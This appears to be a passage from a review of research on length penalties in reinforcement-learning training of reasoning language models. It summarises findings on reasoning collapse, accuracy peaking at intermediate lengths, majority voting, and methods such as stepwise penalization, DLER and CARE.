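Reasoning can also collapse without a length penalty. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports that reasoning shrank to almost nothing after about 70 training steps, once guessing the label directly earned at least as much reward as reasoning first. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO also led to near-empty reasoning. A second method that rewarded good reasoning steps and penalized length kept the reasoning stable, but without the penalty, the reasoning grew uncontrollably long.

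### Accuracy peaks at an intermediate length

Longer reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters with different length penalties and strengths in otherwise identical set-ups. On many maths and programming tests, accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. The clearest case was AIME 2024, where Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with a penalty, using about 6,600 tokens, and 19.5% without one, using over 12,000. But Qwen3-1.7B did as well or slightly better without a penalty.

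The best length also depends on whether people use a single answer or the most common of several. Suppose the correct answer is 13. In ten attempts, a model that writes little answers 13 four times and 15 six times. A model that writes a lot also answers 13 four times, but its six mistakes are all different. Both are right 40% of the time, but the most common answer is correct only for the second model. Similarly, Nohara and colleagues found that the accuracy of the most common answer kept rising with length after the accuracy of single attempts had stopped rising. A penalty tuned for single attempts could therefore harm a system that takes a majority vote.

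He and colleagues compared answers of different lengths to the same problem, sampling 64 answers per problem from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Length mattered mostly on problems the model got right between 25% and 75% of the time. On those problems, accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct answers and lower for shorter and longer answers.

The way the problems were grouped explains part of this pattern. Length can't affect accuracy on problems that a model always or never solves, and Qwen3-4B answered 84% of the "easy" GSM8K problems correctly every time. The result still casts doubt on rules that keep adding tokens as problems get harder, since extra tokens are wasted on a problem that the model can't solve at any length.

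### Tokens that models can do without

The case for length penalties is that much of the reasoning adds little. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split responses into pieces and measured how much each piece raised the model's confidence in the correct answer. Most pieces had little or no effect, and longer responses had a smaller share of useful ones. Their method therefore puts most of the penalty on pieces with small gains. The penalty applies only to correct responses longer than the median correct response to the same problem.

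Across six tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way cut its average output from 9,988 tokens to 4,367, while its average accuracy rose from 42.3% to 46.5%. A 7-billion-parameter model halved its average output length, and its accuracy rose from 57.8% to 59.5%. Some of the accuracy gain may come from the extra training rather than from brevity. The measure may also undervalue search, because ruling out a wrong method can be necessary even when it doesn't immediately make the correct answer more likely.

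Training itself can create some of the excess length. Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train a model on four problems that it never solved, so every attempt earned −0.5. The responses grew longer even though length never earned a higher reward. In their set-up, the penalty for a wrong answer falls mainly on its last tokens, and PPO averages the loss over all its tokens, so the penalty is diluted in a longer answer. Further training on problems that the model sometimes solves shortened its reasoning without any length term in the reward.

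Better training can also make a crude penalty less harmful. *DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, attributes the usual loss of accuracy under truncation to poor optimization. With changes such as normalizing rewards over a batch instead of each group, truncation cut length by more than 70% and gave higher accuracy than earlier methods. Liu and colleagues set target lengths according to difficulty, and their 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 6.1 points on AIME 2024 while using 63% fewer tokens.

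The savings are largest on tasks that need little reasoning. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), a length penalty cut a 7-billion-parameter model's output from 115 tokens to 17 on a yes-or-no question about stories, and accuracy rose from 88.7% to 91.9%. According to the paper, such a penalty is likely to be harder to balance in long-form writing.

Larger models don't necessarily produce more redundant reasoning. *Length Value Model* (2026) gives results for a version of Qwen3-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, trained with a length penalty. Its answers to AIME 2025 became only 15% shorter, from 6,595 tokens to 5,599, but accuracy fell from 60.0% to 51.25%, a loss of between two and three of the test's 30 problems. The model's answers were already fairly short before the penalty, so there may have been less to remove. The models in all these experiments have at most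 32 billion parameters, so the results don't show how much redundant reasoning the strongest current systems produce.

A designer can check during training whether shorter answers are better, rather than assume it. CARE, a method from He and colleagues, samples 16 answers to each problem and compares the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves. It then penalizes length if the shorter half did better, rewards length if the longer half did, and ignores length if they tied. Compared with the same training on correctness alone, CARE raised average accuracy over four tests from 41.2% to 43.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 54.8% to 57.4% at 4 billion, and from 58.6% to 59.6% at 8 billion. All three models also used 8% to 11% fewer tokens.
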